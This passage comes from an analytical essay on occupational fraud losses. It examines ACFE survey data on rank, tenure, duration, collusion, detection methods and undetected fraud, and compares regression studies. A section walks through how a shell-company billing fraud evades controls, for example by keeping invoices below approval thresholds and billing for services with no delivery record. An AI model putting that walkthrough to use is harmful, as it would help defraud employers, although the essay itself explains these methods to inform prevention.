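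Having less time to commit fraud also can't explain much of the difference in losses between perpetrators with six to ten years of service and those with more. In the model, the median duration of a fraud rises only from about 22 months at eight years of service to 24 months at fifteen. The longer-serving group's median loss was 5% higher in the 2020 edition, 82% higher in 2022, 25% higher in 2024 and 45% higher in 2026. Greater authority, knowledge or trust probably accounts for most of this difference, unless the longest-serving perpetrators differ in some other way, such as working for larger organisations.

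### Knowledge of the controls

An accounts clerk learns over the years which invoices the manager reads and which ones nobody checks against a delivery note. In 2018, the ACFE considered this the likely reason that long-serving staff caused larger losses than newer staff of the same rank. In 2020, it added that staff may also learn from colleagues who have already committed fraud successfully. The ACFE did not measure what perpetrators knew for either report, so this explanation is inferred from the fact that promotion does not fully account for the larger losses.

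The nearly equal monthly loss rates are compatible with the explanation that long-serving staff know the gaps in controls. Someone who knows which amounts attract attention can keep each theft small enough to escape notice and continue for years. Tenure also made the most difference among staff-level employees, who have the least formal authority and so perhaps the most to gain from knowing the gaps. But employers' trust in long-serving staff would produce the same pattern.

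Long-serving staff may also know more people who could help them commit fraud. In the 2022 feature, 64% of perpetrators with more than ten years of service had accomplices, against 56% of those with five years or less. This difference probably has only a small effect on losses. If frauds with accomplices typically cost three times as much as those by one person, an increase of eight percentage points in their share would raise the geometric mean loss by only about 9%.

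The feature has no breakdown by type of scheme, so it can't show whether long-serving staff choose costlier kinds of fraud. One indirect sign that they take more bribes is that examiners reported an unusually close association with a supplier or customer for 25% of the long-serving group and 17% of the shorter-serving one. This warning sign is more common in corruption cases (29% in 2026) than in all cases (17%). However, people who have dealt with the same suppliers for fifteen years tend to be close to them whether or not they take bribes.

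### Trust and Cressey's embezzlers

The ACFE argued in 2004 that the more an organisation relies on someone, the more freedom that person receives and the greater the risk of fraud. PropertyCasualty360's *5 tips for tackling the risk of embezzlement* (2018) describes a trusted and well-liked financial manager at a county court office who took about $1 million over ten years. She stole from an account that pooled traffic fines and court fees, and forged bank slips to hide it. The loss reached $1 million because nobody stopped her for a decade. Her thefts averaged about $8,300 a month, slightly less than the median loss in the 2026 data divided by the median duration, which is $8,700 a month.

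The survey offers some support for trust as an explanation. In the 2022 feature, long-serving perpetrators showed more warning signs than shorter-serving ones. 19% were unwilling to share their duties, compared with 11% of the shorter-serving group, and 43% lived beyond their means, compared with 36%. Their frauds still took longer to detect. In the 2020 edition, the ACFE noted that someone at the organisation had noticed these signs before the fraud came to light, so colleagues may have given a trusted person the benefit of the doubt. However, colleagues have more time to notice warning signs in a two-year fraud than in a ten-month one, which could also explain why long-serving perpetrators showed more of them.

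Research on trusted offenders goes back to the criminologist Donald Cressey, whose *Other People's Money* (1953) drew on interviews with imprisoned embezzlers. The reference publisher EBSCO gives the number of prisoners as 502, while the Journal of Accountancy gives it as nearly 200. Cressey studied people who had taken a position of trust in good faith and later abused it. He argued that they did so when they had a financial problem they felt unable to tell anyone about, realised they could solve it secretly by abusing their position, and found a way to justify this to themselves, such as by calling the theft a loan.

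Cressey's account helps explain why someone might steal after years of honest work, since a gambling debt or a failed investment can arise at any time. Klenowski and Copes (2013) retested the account in *Looking Back at Other People's Money* and found strong evidence that offenders' justifications matter, but unshareable problems seemed less important than they once were. Other researchers, whose work the Journal of Accountancy describes, traced employee theft mainly to job dissatisfaction.

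This research is of limited use for explaining how tenure affects losses. Embezzlement is by definition the theft of entrusted property, so everyone Cressey interviewed had held a position of trust, whether for one year or for twenty. He also had no comparison group of honest employees with similar debts. The ACFE's figures measure how much people have taken by the time someone finds out, which Cressey's theory of why trusted people start to steal does not address.

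### Whether long service makes fraud more likely

All the figures are losses per case, so they don't show whether long-serving staff are more likely to commit fraud. As with rank, the survey can't be used to calculate a rate of fraud per employee, because the ACFE doesn't know how many staff have each length of service. People with more than ten years of service committed 21% of the frauds in 2026, which would be a low share if they made up 30% of the workforce and a high one if they made up 15%.

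The case counts don't show that newer staff are more prone to fraud, either. The ACFE points out that people with no more than about five years of service committed most of the frauds, but they may also have made up most of the staff. The tenure groups also span different numbers of years. The first covers one year and contains 10% of cases. The next runs to about five years and contains 45%, or roughly 10% for each year of service. The six-to-ten-year group contains 23%, or about 5% a year. This drop after five years could mean that people become less prone to fraud, or only that many have left by then.

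An organisation deciding whom to monitor needs the expected loss per person, which is the rate of fraud multiplied by the mean loss. The mean loss for people with over ten years of service was 3.5 times that for people in their first year. Long-serving staff would therefore have a lower expected loss per person if they committed fraud at less than about 28% of the newcomers' rate, but the survey data are not enough to tell whether they do.

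### Clean records and background checks

Most perpetrators had no record that would have identified them in advance. In the 2026 cases, 88% had never faced a fraud charge or conviction, 6% had faced a charge without a conviction and 4% had a conviction. Victim organisations had run background checks on 64% of the perpetrators before hiring them, and 88% of those checks found nothing of concern. The other 12% revealed a warning sign, but the organisation hired the person anyway.

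A clean record is weak evidence that an applicant is honest, because most honest people and most fraudsters have one. Suppose that 97% of honest staff have no fraud charge or conviction, compared with 88% of fraudsters. A clean record then multiplies the odds that someone will commit fraud by 0.88 / 0.97, or about 0.91. If the odds were 1 in 100 before the check, they are about 1 in 110 after it.

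Background checks could prevent many frauds even if most perpetrators in these figures had clean records. An applicant whom an employer rejects after a bad check can't defraud that employer and so never enters the data.

Records also miss many past offenders. Victim organisations referred only 54% of the 2026 cases to law enforcement. In ASIS International's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks*, a fraud specialist warns that perpetrators in unreported cases can look for new jobs without a background check revealing anything. Some organisations already knew about earlier misconduct. About 14% of perpetrators had previously been dismissed or otherwise disciplined for fraud. In 65% of those cases, the victim organisation itself had imposed at least some of the discipline, so roughly one perpetrator in eleven had already been disciplined for fraud by the same employer.

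Records are even less useful for identifying the people who cause the largest losses. In the 2022 feature, 3% of perpetrators with more than ten years of service had a criminal record, compared with 8% of those with five years or less. Previous employers or the victim organisation had dismissed or punished 9% of the long-serving group for fraud-related conduct, compared with 21% of the shorter-serving group. For anyone in the long-serving group, a hiring check would have been at least ten years old and could not have picked up debts or grievances that arose later.

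## How long frauds run and what each month costs

Losses differ much more between short and long frauds than between ranks or lengths of service. In the 2026 data, frauds that ran for more than five years caused a median loss 28 times that of frauds that ended within six months.

| Duration | Share of cases | Median loss | Midpoint of the band | Median loss divided by midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
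| 6 months or less | 33% | $40,000 | 3.5 months | $11,400 a month |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 | 9.5 months | $10,500 a month |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 | 15.5 months | $9,700 a month |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 | 21.5 months | $7,800 a month |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 | 30.5 months | $8,200 a month |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 | 42.5 months | $10,100 a month |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 | 54.5 months | $14,700 a month |
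| Over 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 | – | – |

The median fraud lasted 12 months, but 22% lasted more than two years. The 19–24 month band contains more cases than the one before it, probably because many examiners round durations to two years.

### Losses roughly in proportion to time

The last two columns are not the ACFE's figures but a simple calculation from them. The loss per month stays between about $8,000 and $15,000 while the duration increases sixteenfold. Another way to test the relation is to fit a curve of the form

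loss = c × (duration)^k

to the seven bands that have a midpoint. If k is 1, losses are proportional to time, and if k is 2, a fraud that lasts twice as long costs four times as much. The best fit is k = 1.01 when every band counts equally and k = 0.91 when the bands are weighted by their number of cases. Both are close to proportional.

A constant monthly loss describes the whole range better than exponential growth does, although frauds of more than four years do seem to cost more per month than shorter ones. Exponential growth would mean that losses rise by the same percentage with each extra month. The middle of the table somewhat fits this, since each extra year raises the median loss by about 70% to 85% between the 7–12 month band and the 49–60 month band. But growth is faster than that at the start of the table and slower at the end. Frauds of 7–12 months cost 2.5 times as much as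 frauds only about six months shorter. The typical fraud in the last band probably ran for a little over six years, judging by how quickly the number of cases falls from one band to the next. Exponential growth at the same pace as in the middle bands would put its median loss near $2 million, well above the actual $1.1 million.

These medians come from different cases, so individual frauds could speed up over time even though the monthly loss looks constant across cases. Suppose one employee steals $10,000 a month and is caught after six months. Another steals $5,000 a month in the first year, $10,000 in the second and $20,000 in the third. The first fraud averages $10,000 a month and the second about $11,700, even though the second employee's monthly theft quadrupled. The same thing would happen across the survey if people who start with large thefts tend to get caught early and only those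 who start small last for years.

An employer therefore can't use the table to work out what one more month of an existing fraud would cost. Between adjacent midpoints, the median loss rises by $3,000 to $31,000 for each extra month, depending on the pair.

Long frauds also differ from short ones in who commits them and how. Frauds by executives and financial statement frauds both tend to be long and costly, so they probably raise the medians in the longer bands. Expense fraud probably lowers them, because it lasts a median of 18 months, longer than any other kind except financial statement fraud, but costs only $1,900 a month. It may last so long because small false claims attract little attention.

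### Shorter frauds since 2016

The median fraud lasted 18 months in both the 2014 edition (PropertyCasualty360's *Think fraud prevention is expensive*, 2014) and the 2016 edition. The median then fell to 16 months in 2018, 14 in 2020 and 12 in 2022, and hasn't changed since.

The median loss fell by 31% between 2016 and 2026, and the median duration fell by 33%. Dividing the median loss by the median duration gives about $8,300 a month in 2016 and $8,700 in 2026, before adjusting for inflation. The typical fraud seems to have cost less because it ended sooner, not because perpetrators took less each month. The 2024 edition doesn't fit this pattern, because the median loss rose to $145,000 while the duration stayed at 12 months, which the ACFE links to the COVID-19 pandemic. The ACFE also publishes its own loss rate, which it probably calculates case by case. That rate was $8,300 a month in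 2020, according to Security Magazine's *Average fraud costs companies more than $1.5 million* (2020), and $9,400 in 2026.

Faster detection may explain the shorter durations, but the mix of cases has also changed from one edition to the next. Better detection can also lengthen the recorded durations for a while, because a new check may uncover frauds that have been running for years.

### How a fraud stays hidden

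A fraud that lasts a year has to get past twelve monthly closings of the accounts and often an audit. Most of these checks compare two records, such as an invoice and an order or the ledger and a bank statement, so a perpetrator can defeat them by making the records agree.

Perpetrators concealed the fraud in all but 11% of the 2026 cases. They created false paper documents in 39% of cases and altered genuine ones in 33%. They created false electronic files in 28% and altered genuine ones in the same share. Tampering with the accounts themselves was less common. Perpetrators entered false transactions in the accounting system in 19% of cases, altered existing ones in 14% and deleted or omitted them in 12%. Only 7% of cases involved a forced or altered reconciliation, the comparison of two sets of records that should match. Counting all methods, each concealed fraud involved about three on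 average.

False documents may be more common than false accounting entries because more people can produce them. A salesperson can edit a receipt but usually can't post to the ledger. A false document can also make the accounting entry look correct, since a bookkeeper who receives a convincing invoice will enter it in good faith.

Some kinds of concealment need constant attention. An employee who intercepts customers' complaints or covers each missing payment with the next one risks discovery as soon as a colleague takes over the work. This may be why refusal to take vacations has a median loss of $250,000, one of the five highest among the warning signs on the ACFE's web page for the 2026 edition.

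### A shell-company fraud step by step

Someone who commits billing fraud through a shell company, a business that exists only on paper, can get past several routine checks in turn. *Is your business inadvertently paying a shell company*, a guide by the accounting firm Miller Kaplan, gives the example of an accounting employee who knows that his company rarely scrutinises invoices for less than $3,000.

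The fraudster first registers a business name and opens a bank account for it. He may need little else apart from a post office box, according to *Billing Schemes*, a guide from AGA, an association of government accountants. Anyone who then checks the list of payments for staff names will see only what looks like an ordinary supplier.

Next, the company has to become an approved supplier. At this step, someone independent can check that the business exists and who owns it. In one case in Journal of Accountancy's *Procurement to pay fraud*, this check would have exposed the shell company before the employer hired it. The check fails if the employee who proposes a supplier also sets it up in the system. It can also fail if only that employee understands the service. JD Supra's *The top risk factor for shell companies* describes how colleagues stop asking questions when only one person has the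 expertise to choose and oversee a supplier.

The employee then sends an invoice. Companies commonly check an invoice against the purchase order and a record that the goods arrived. Fake suppliers get around this check by charging for services, such as consulting, for which the only evidence of delivery may be the word of the person who ordered them. Weaver's *Bogus Vendors May Be Costing Your Company a Bundle* explains that billing for goods usually requires an accomplice at the receiving dock who records a false delivery and adjusts the inventory.

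Someone must also approve the invoice, and keeping it at $2,900 avoids the closer review that begins at $3,000. Weaver, also an accounting firm, instead expects fewer and larger invoices, because every transaction adds a risk of discovery. Which approach is safer for the perpetrator presumably depends on how much stricter the review of large invoices is.

A cheque can expose the fraud if it goes to an address that somebody recognises. In a case from Internal Auditor's *Buying Into Trouble*, an assistant avoided this by offering to collect the supplier's cheques and deliver them on her way home. Someone then cashed them at several money service stores. The scheme cost the employer more than $75,000. Her manager, who had worked with her for over five years, knew nothing about it.

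According to the Arizona Auditor General's *Fraud Prevention Alert*, billing schemes are especially difficult to detect because the accounts still reconcile. Once the employer has paid, the recorded expense matches both an invoice and a bank withdrawal.

The remaining check is to compare spending with the budget or with earlier years. Three invoices of $2,900 a month come to $104,400 a year, almost exactly the median loss in the survey. A company that spends $2 million a year on consultants would see its consulting costs rise by only about 5%. In a case described by the Journal of Accountancy, an investigator found a shell company by comparing each category of cost over five years. He noticed a small increase in consulting expenses and went through the suppliers. One of them, SJR Enterprises, had been on the books for nearly 24 months, and its bills had become larger and more frequent.

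### How frauds come to light

Concealment works mainly against people who check records, which may be why so many discoveries come from people who noticed something else.

| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases, 2026 | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 months |
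| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| By accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated transaction or data monitoring | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Surveillance or monitoring | 2% | 6 months |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | 24 months |
| Confession | 1% | 14 months |
| Other | 5% | – |

Tips have been the most common detection method in every edition. Employees gave 55% of them in 2026, so employee tips uncovered roughly one fraud in four. Customers gave 21% of tips and suppliers 11%. A customer who receives a reminder for a bill they have already paid has evidence that the perpetrator can't alter.

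Research on a different kind of fraud has similar findings. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied all reported fraud cases at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees, the media and industry regulators played a larger role in detecting fraud than investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. People were more likely to report a fraud if they had access to information or the prospect of a financial reward.

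Automated monitoring detected only 3% of the frauds in the ACFE's survey, but this figure may understate its effectiveness. Many organisations don't use it, and if an alert stops a false payment on the first day, an examiner may never have a case to report. The survey also records only the initial method of detection, as the examiner understood it, so if an alert prompts an internal audit that finds a fraud, the detection could be attributed to the audit.

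### Why the fastest method may not be the best

Frauds found by surveillance had run for a median of 6 months, and those reported to the organisation by law enforcement for 24 months. The ACFE suggests that active methods, in which an organisation looks for fraud, can uncover it up to four times faster than passive ones, in which the organisation learns of it without trying. In the 2014 edition, frauds discovered passively also lasted longer and cost more, PropertyCasualty360 reported. But the difference isn't consistent in the 2026 edition, where frauds discovered by accident had the same median duration as those found by internal auditors or managers.

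Comparing durations in this way doesn't measure how effective each method is. Suppose that monitoring catches 5% of running frauds each month and tips catch 1%. Monitoring then finds five times as many frauds, but the median duration of the frauds found is about 11 months for both methods, because both catch frauds from the same pool each month.

The durations probably differ both because the methods find different frauds and because they work better at different stages. A camera can catch someone taking cash from a safe, but not a finance director who books false sales. Thefts of cash on hand have the shortest median duration of any scheme, at 9 months. External auditors usually check the accounts once a year, so even a fraud they find at the first opportunity may have been running for months. And a fraud that the police report to an employer after two years has already got past the employer's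 own checks for that long.

The numbers of cases are also small. The table of losses by detection method contains 34 frauds found by surveillance and 32 reported by law enforcement. Testing whether a method shortens frauds would require comparing similar frauds at organisations that do and don't use it. A later section covers the evidence on controls.

### Frauds that nobody finds

The survey covers only detected frauds, and their durations may not be typical of all frauds. Economists face the same problem with cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. In *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration*, Harrington and Wei modelled how cartels form, collapse and get discovered to work out how unrepresentative the discovered ones could be.

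An example shows how large the error could be for fraud. Suppose half of all frauds have an 8% chance of discovery each month and the other half have none. In both groups, 4% of perpetrators stop each month for their own reasons, such as a new job. Employers then detect two-thirds of the frauds in the first group and none in the second, or a third of all frauds. The detected frauds last 8 months on average, while all frauds last an average of 17 months.

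The survey could also overstate the typical duration, because many undetected frauds may be single thefts by people who never steal again. Asking examiners for their largest case has the same effect, since larger frauds tend to last longer. Nobody knows which of these biases is stronger.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen as a natural experiment to estimate how much fraud remains undetected. Andersen audited about a fifth of large US listed companies, including Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. After the scandal, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also looked more closely at these companies.

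They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The estimate requires two assumptions. One is that fraud had been equally common in both groups before the scandal. The other is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients. If p is the share of companies committing fraud and d is the normal chance of detection, then the share of companies with a revealed fraud is p × d among the others and p × 1 among Andersen's former clients. Dividing the first by the second removes p and leaves d:

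d = share with a revealed fraud among other companies / share among former Andersen clients

For example, one of the paper's four measures counts companies that had to correct their published accounts for reasons other than clerical errors. The published totals imply that 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 of the 2,404 other companies (4.9%) did so. Dividing 4.9% by 14.4% gives 0.34, so only about a third of such misstatements would normally come to light.

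The other measures gave 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors exposed, 0.47 for securities fraud in general and 0.52 for cases where the SEC took accounting enforcement action. Dyck and colleagues consider the method most reliable for corrected accounts and auditor-exposed fraud. Their best estimate, which combines these two measures, is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. On this estimate, about two-thirds of corporate fraud goes undetected.

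The second assumption is almost certainly too strong, since some frauds must have escaped the extra scrutiny too, which would make the true detection rate even lower than the estimate. The first assumption is more vulnerable, because a higher rate of fraud among Andersen's clients would look like better detection. Dyck and colleagues tested it with eight measures of fraud or likely fraud from 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that fraud was more common among Andersen's clients. They also repeated the comparison for 2004–2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, and found no statistically significant difference between former Andersen clients and other companies. If the scrutiny had only brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway, the former Andersen clients should have had fewer revelations in those years.

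The measure based on auditors' discoveries includes only 21 frauds, and the published ratio implies that 7 of them were at former Andersen clients. If that 7 had been two or three higher or lower, the result would have changed considerably, although the larger sample of corrected accounts points to a similar rate.

The estimate is also based on companies that allegedly misled their investors, whereas most cases in the ACFE's survey involve people who stole from their employer. A missing payment may be easier to notice than an inflated asset value, but large listed companies have more outsiders examining their accounts than a typical employer does. The one-third figure therefore can't be applied directly to embezzlement or false invoices, though it makes it hard to assume that organisations find most fraud.

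*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing lasted a median of about three years, compared with 12 months in the ACFE's survey, which selected cases differently. The mean was about seven years, because two cases lasted 26 and 38 years.

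Much of this difference may come from how the cases were chosen, since a scandal that lasted for decades is more likely to make a list of notable cases than one that ended in a few months. The figure also excludes one-off events, and only 23% of the 30 cases were fraud. Others involved safety violations and other wrongdoing, often by the organisation itself. Wrongdoing by an organisation may last longer because the people who could stop it may be responsible for it.

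Slow reporting probably accounts for only part of the three years. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, even though Beri and Baker found that 57% to 67% suffered retaliation. Half reported first to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to an outsider, so in many cases the first report evidently didn't settle the matter.

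## Whether authority, tenure and time each matter on their own

In the 2026 data, the median loss was 9.5 times as large for owners and executives as for employees, 4 times as large for the longest-serving perpetrators as for the newest, and 28 times as large for the longest frauds as for the shortest. If these ratios could be multiplied, a fraud of more than five years by a long-serving executive would cost about 1,060 times as much as a short one by a new employee. Even if the new employee took only $10,000, the executive would typically take more than $10 million, over three times the 75th percentile loss for all owners and executives.

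We can't simply multiply the ratios because the factors overlap. Executives tend to be older and to have served longer, and their frauds last longer. The overlap between rank and tenure seems fairly small. In the ACFE's 2022 figures, multiplying the ratio for rank (6.7) by the ratio for tenure (2.8) predicts a 19-fold gap between long-serving executives and newer employees, and the actual gap was 17-fold. In 2020 the prediction was 20-fold and the actual gap was 14-fold. Rank and duration overlap much more. About half of the gap between executives and employees comes from longer frauds, so multiplying the ratios for rank and duration would count that half twice.

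### How one factor can stand in for another

Long-serving staff can cause larger average losses than new staff even when only rank affects the size of a loss. Suppose that every fraud by an employee costs $50,000 and every fraud by an executive costs $500,000, regardless of how long the person has worked there. Suppose also that executives commit 10 of every 100 frauds by new staff but 40 of every 100 by long-serving staff, because it takes time to reach the top.

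| Invented data | Frauds by employees | Frauds by executives | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New staff | 90 at $50,000 | 10 at $500,000 | $95,000 |
| Long-serving staff | 60 at $50,000 | 40 at $500,000 | $230,000 |

Long-serving staff cause 2.4 times the average loss of new staff, although tenure makes no difference to how much anyone steals. Statisticians call this confounding. Comparing people of the same rank would make the gap disappear, and a regression makes such comparisons for several factors at once. A simple model of fraud losses might be

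ln(loss) = a + b × rank + c × tenure + d × collusion + error

where b, c and d measure how the logarithm of the loss changes with one factor while the others stay the same. In the invented example, c would be zero. The method only works if the factors vary separately. If every executive had 20 years of service and no employee did, no regression could tell the effect of rank from that of tenure.

Age is confounded with position in the ACFE's data. In the 2026 edition, perpetrators over 60 caused a median loss of $850,000, 47 times the $18,000 for those under 26. This gap is much wider than the one between ranks, but it probably reflects the posts that older people hold more than age itself.

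Greenlee, Fischer and colleagues (2006), in *An Investigation of Fraud in Nonprofit Organizations*, published figures that make it possible to check this on a small scale. They studied 58 frauds from the ACFE's 2004 survey and calculated how strongly each pair of traits was correlated, but did not run a regression because they had so few cases. Their correlations are enough to work out how closely one trait is related to loss when another stays constant. For tenure, with salary constant, the calculation is

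(0.48 − 0.53 × 0.37) / √[(1 − 0.53²)(1 − 0.37²)] = 0.36

Here the correlation is 0.48 between tenure and loss, 0.53 between salary and loss, and 0.37 between tenure and salary. Repeating the step for a third trait gives the last column of this table.

| Trait | Correlation with loss | Correlation with the other two traits constant |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Tenure | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Age | 0.48 | 0.12 |

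Most of the relation between age and loss disappears, but about three-fifths of the relation remains for both salary (a rough stand-in for rank) and tenure. With only about 50 cases, the margin of error is around ±0.3, so the results for salary and tenure are only just distinguishable from zero. Greenlee and colleagues describe tenure as service before detection, so a long fraud adds to the perpetrator's tenure.

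### Results of the regression studies

In *Thieves from within*, Peltier-Rivest and Lanoue (2012) ran a regression on cases from the ACFE's 2006 survey in Canada. Position, gender, education and collusion all seemed to affect losses when analysed separately, but only position and collusion were statistically significant when the traits were analysed together.

This result may explain why, in the 2026 data, perpetrators with a postgraduate degree caused a median loss 4.3 times that of perpetrators who had not gone beyond high school. Graduates may cause larger losses mainly because they hold higher posts. But a trait that loses its statistical significance may still have an effect too small for the sample to detect. Education may also matter indirectly, by helping people reach posts from which they can steal more.

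Holtfreter's *Determinants of fraud losses in nonprofit organizations* (2008) used regressions on 128 frauds at nonprofit organisations to examine the offender's age, gender, education and position, and the victim's size and controls. Women at first appeared to cause larger losses, but further analysis pointed to differences between the organisations instead. Greenlee and colleagues found larger losses among men, also at nonprofits, and gender was not significant in the full Canadian model. Because the direction changes between samples, gender is unlikely to have a stable effect on losses.

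The clearest evidence against a separate effect of tenure comes from *Analysis of predictors of organizational losses due to occupational corruption* (Timofeyev, 2015), which covers 1,694 corruption cases that certified fraud examiners in 37 countries reported between 2002 and 2011. Losses were higher when the perpetrator had a higher income or a position with an information advantage, and when the victim had higher revenue. Neither tenure nor earlier punishment for fraud predicted losses. Differences between individual cases explained much more of the variation in losses than differences between countries did.

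Tenure may still affect losses from other frauds. Timofeyev studied only corruption, where a buyer's power to award contracts may matter more than knowing, after years in the job, which invoices nobody checks. Income and inside information also tend to increase with service. If long service increases losses through better-paid posts or more knowledge, a model that already includes income and information advantages would show little separate effect of tenure.

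Feess and Timofeyev (2020), in *Behavioral Red Flags and Loss Sizes from Asset Misappropriation*, also used ACFE data to study theft and misuse of assets in the United States. They grouped perpetrators' warning signs into six factors. Losses were significantly larger when perpetrators had financial difficulties or a "wheeler-dealer" attitude, meaning a habit of shrewd or unscrupulous dealing, but not when they had private problems unrelated to money. In the 2026 survey, the wheeler-dealer attitude was also one of the four warning signs whose frauds had the longest median durations, so some of its effect on losses may come from longer frauds.

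The abstracts by Peltier-Rivest and Lanoue and by Timofeyev do not include duration among the predictors, and Holtfreter does not list it among the offender and victim characteristics. Feess and Timofeyev report results on warning signs, not duration. These studies therefore offer no direct evidence on how much rank matters among frauds that lasted equally long.

### What adjusting for duration removes

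Adding duration to a regression might seem an obvious improvement, but it changes what the result for rank means. If executives can delay discovery, longer frauds are one of the ways in which authority increases losses. Suppose that

ln(loss) = a + b × rank + k × ln(duration)

ln(duration) = c + g × rank

where rank is 1 for executives and 0 for employees. The total effect of rank is then b + k × g. The first part is the direct effect, and the second comes from longer frauds. A regression that includes duration estimates only b.

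The 2026 medians give a rough idea of the difference. If losses are proportional to time, k is 1. The 3.3-fold gap in monthly losses makes b about 1.19, and the 2.9-fold gap in durations makes g about 1.06. Their sum is 2.25, the logarithm of 9.5. If executives and employees differed in no other relevant way, a regression without duration would therefore show a gap of about 9.5-fold, and one with duration a gap of about 3.3-fold. An employer who wants to know how much more an executive's fraud is likely to cost needs the first figure. The second measures only how much more an executive takes in the same amount of time.

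The type of scheme raises the same issue. In ASIS International's *Analyzing the Occupational Fraud Problem*, an expert explains that senior staff can commit financial statement fraud because they have access to the accounts and can tell others to change the numbers. Comparing only frauds of the same type would remove this part of authority's effect too.

For tenure, adjusting for duration would remove nearly the whole gap in losses, since long-serving staff took only slightly more each month. The adjustment may be more appropriate here, because their frauds may have lasted longer only because they had more time available. An employee with 15 years of service who begins a fraud today has had no more time to carry it out than a new colleague who begins one on the same day.

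Even a regression that includes duration could mislead, because the amount stolen may affect how quickly the fraud is detected. Among frauds that lasted three years, those by employees may mostly involve small monthly thefts, since larger ones would have been detected sooner. Executives may be able to hide large thefts for just as long. Comparing frauds of equal duration could then exaggerate how much more executives usually take each month.

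### Collusion as a rival explanation

The strongest rival to the three factors is the number of people involved. Like rank, it remained significant in the Canadian regression.

| Perpetrators | Share of cases, 2026 | Median loss | Median duration | Loss rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months | $4,600 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months | $10,400 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months | $27,000 |

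Since the median duration is the same in all three groups, the difference in median losses comes entirely from the amount lost per month. Groups of three or more caused 5.4 times the loss of single perpetrators at the 25th percentile and 6.4 times at the 75th, so a few unusual cases can't explain the gap. Multiplying mean losses by the number of cases suggests that these groups caused about 58% of all losses, more than the 44% caused by owners and executives. The two shares overlap because executives also take part in group frauds.

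The ACFE suggests that accomplices can bypass controls more easily. This is plausible, since a rule that two people must approve a payment fails if both are involved in the fraud. But groups may also take more because more people want a share. Two perpetrators took a median of about $62,500 each, not much more than the $55,000 for one person acting alone. A group of six that took $324,000 would get $54,000 each. The ACFE doesn't publish the average size of the larger groups, so its figures can't show whether collusion increases the amount stolen per person.

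How often people collude also depends on the type of fraud. More than half of corruption and financial statement fraud cases involved several people, and corruption includes bribery, which requires someone to pay the bribe. Median losses were $372,000 when the accomplices included customers, $240,000 when they included suppliers and $200,000 when they included other employees. Large losses may also lead investigators to search harder for accomplices, which would make collusion look more expensive than it is.

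Collusion seems to be more than a proxy for rank or tenure, however. In the figures from Greenlee and colleagues, the number of perpetrators correlated with loss at 0.41, but with salary at only 0.19, tenure at 0.08 and age at −0.04. Controlling for collusion would therefore probably change the results for the other traits only slightly, at least at nonprofits.

### Fraud cases from Secret Service files

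*Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) provides a check on the ACFE pattern because its data were collected differently. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Insider Threat Center analysed 80 frauds, 67 by insiders and 13 by outsiders, mostly against financial firms in the United States. They started with Secret Service files and added court records, press reports and interviews with investigators. All but one of the insider cases ended in a finding of guilt.

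In the 47 insider cases with a known timeline, the fraud began on average more than five years after hiring and went undetected for another 32 months. The gap between hiring and fraud suggests that many perpetrators worked honestly for years first, although some may have begun stealing earlier than investigators knew. The study did not compare losses by length of service, so these figures don't show that tenure increases losses.

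The results for rank are more informative. The study compared 31 managers, including vice-presidents and bank officers, with 30 other staff. Managers' frauds lasted an average of 33 months and had a median loss of $200,106, against 18 months and $112,188 for the others. Both figures are about 1.8 times as high for managers, so dividing median loss by average duration gives almost the same monthly amount for each group, a little over $6,000. In the ACFE data, too, longer duration explained most of the gap in losses between managers and employees.

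This calculation combines median losses with average durations, but average losses lead to a similar conclusion. The managers' average of $1.5 million apparently includes one fraud of $28 million. Without it, the average would be about $620,000, or $18,800 a month, compared with $16,000 a month for non-managers. The durations are less certain, because an overall average of 32 months is hard to reconcile with averages of 33 and 18 for two groups of almost equal size. The researchers probably calculated these averages from different sets of cases.

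Collusion can't explain much of this gap. Only 16% of the frauds involved collusion, and only one fraud involved other insiders. By comparison, 49% of the ACFE's 2026 cases had more than one perpetrator. Some managers manipulated subordinates, but apparently few needed a willing accomplice on the staff.

Control over the records may help people avoid detection as much as a senior title does. The six accountants among the non-managers continued their fraud for an average of 41 months, longer than the managers, and caused average losses of $472,096. Cummings and colleagues note that accountants were often the first and last line of defence for proper accounting. Fraud by the 14 customer service employees lasted only 10 months, although they took more each month ($18,350, against $11,627 for the accountants). Six accountants are too few to establish a general rule.

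### Why long frauds cost only a little more in that study

Duration and loss were much less closely related than in the ACFE data. Frauds that lasted 32 months or more cost an average of about $479,000, only a quarter more than the $382,750 average for shorter ones. In the ACFE's 2026 data, frauds that lasted more than two years typically cost about six times as much as shorter ones, based on the geometric mean of the median losses in each group's duration bands.

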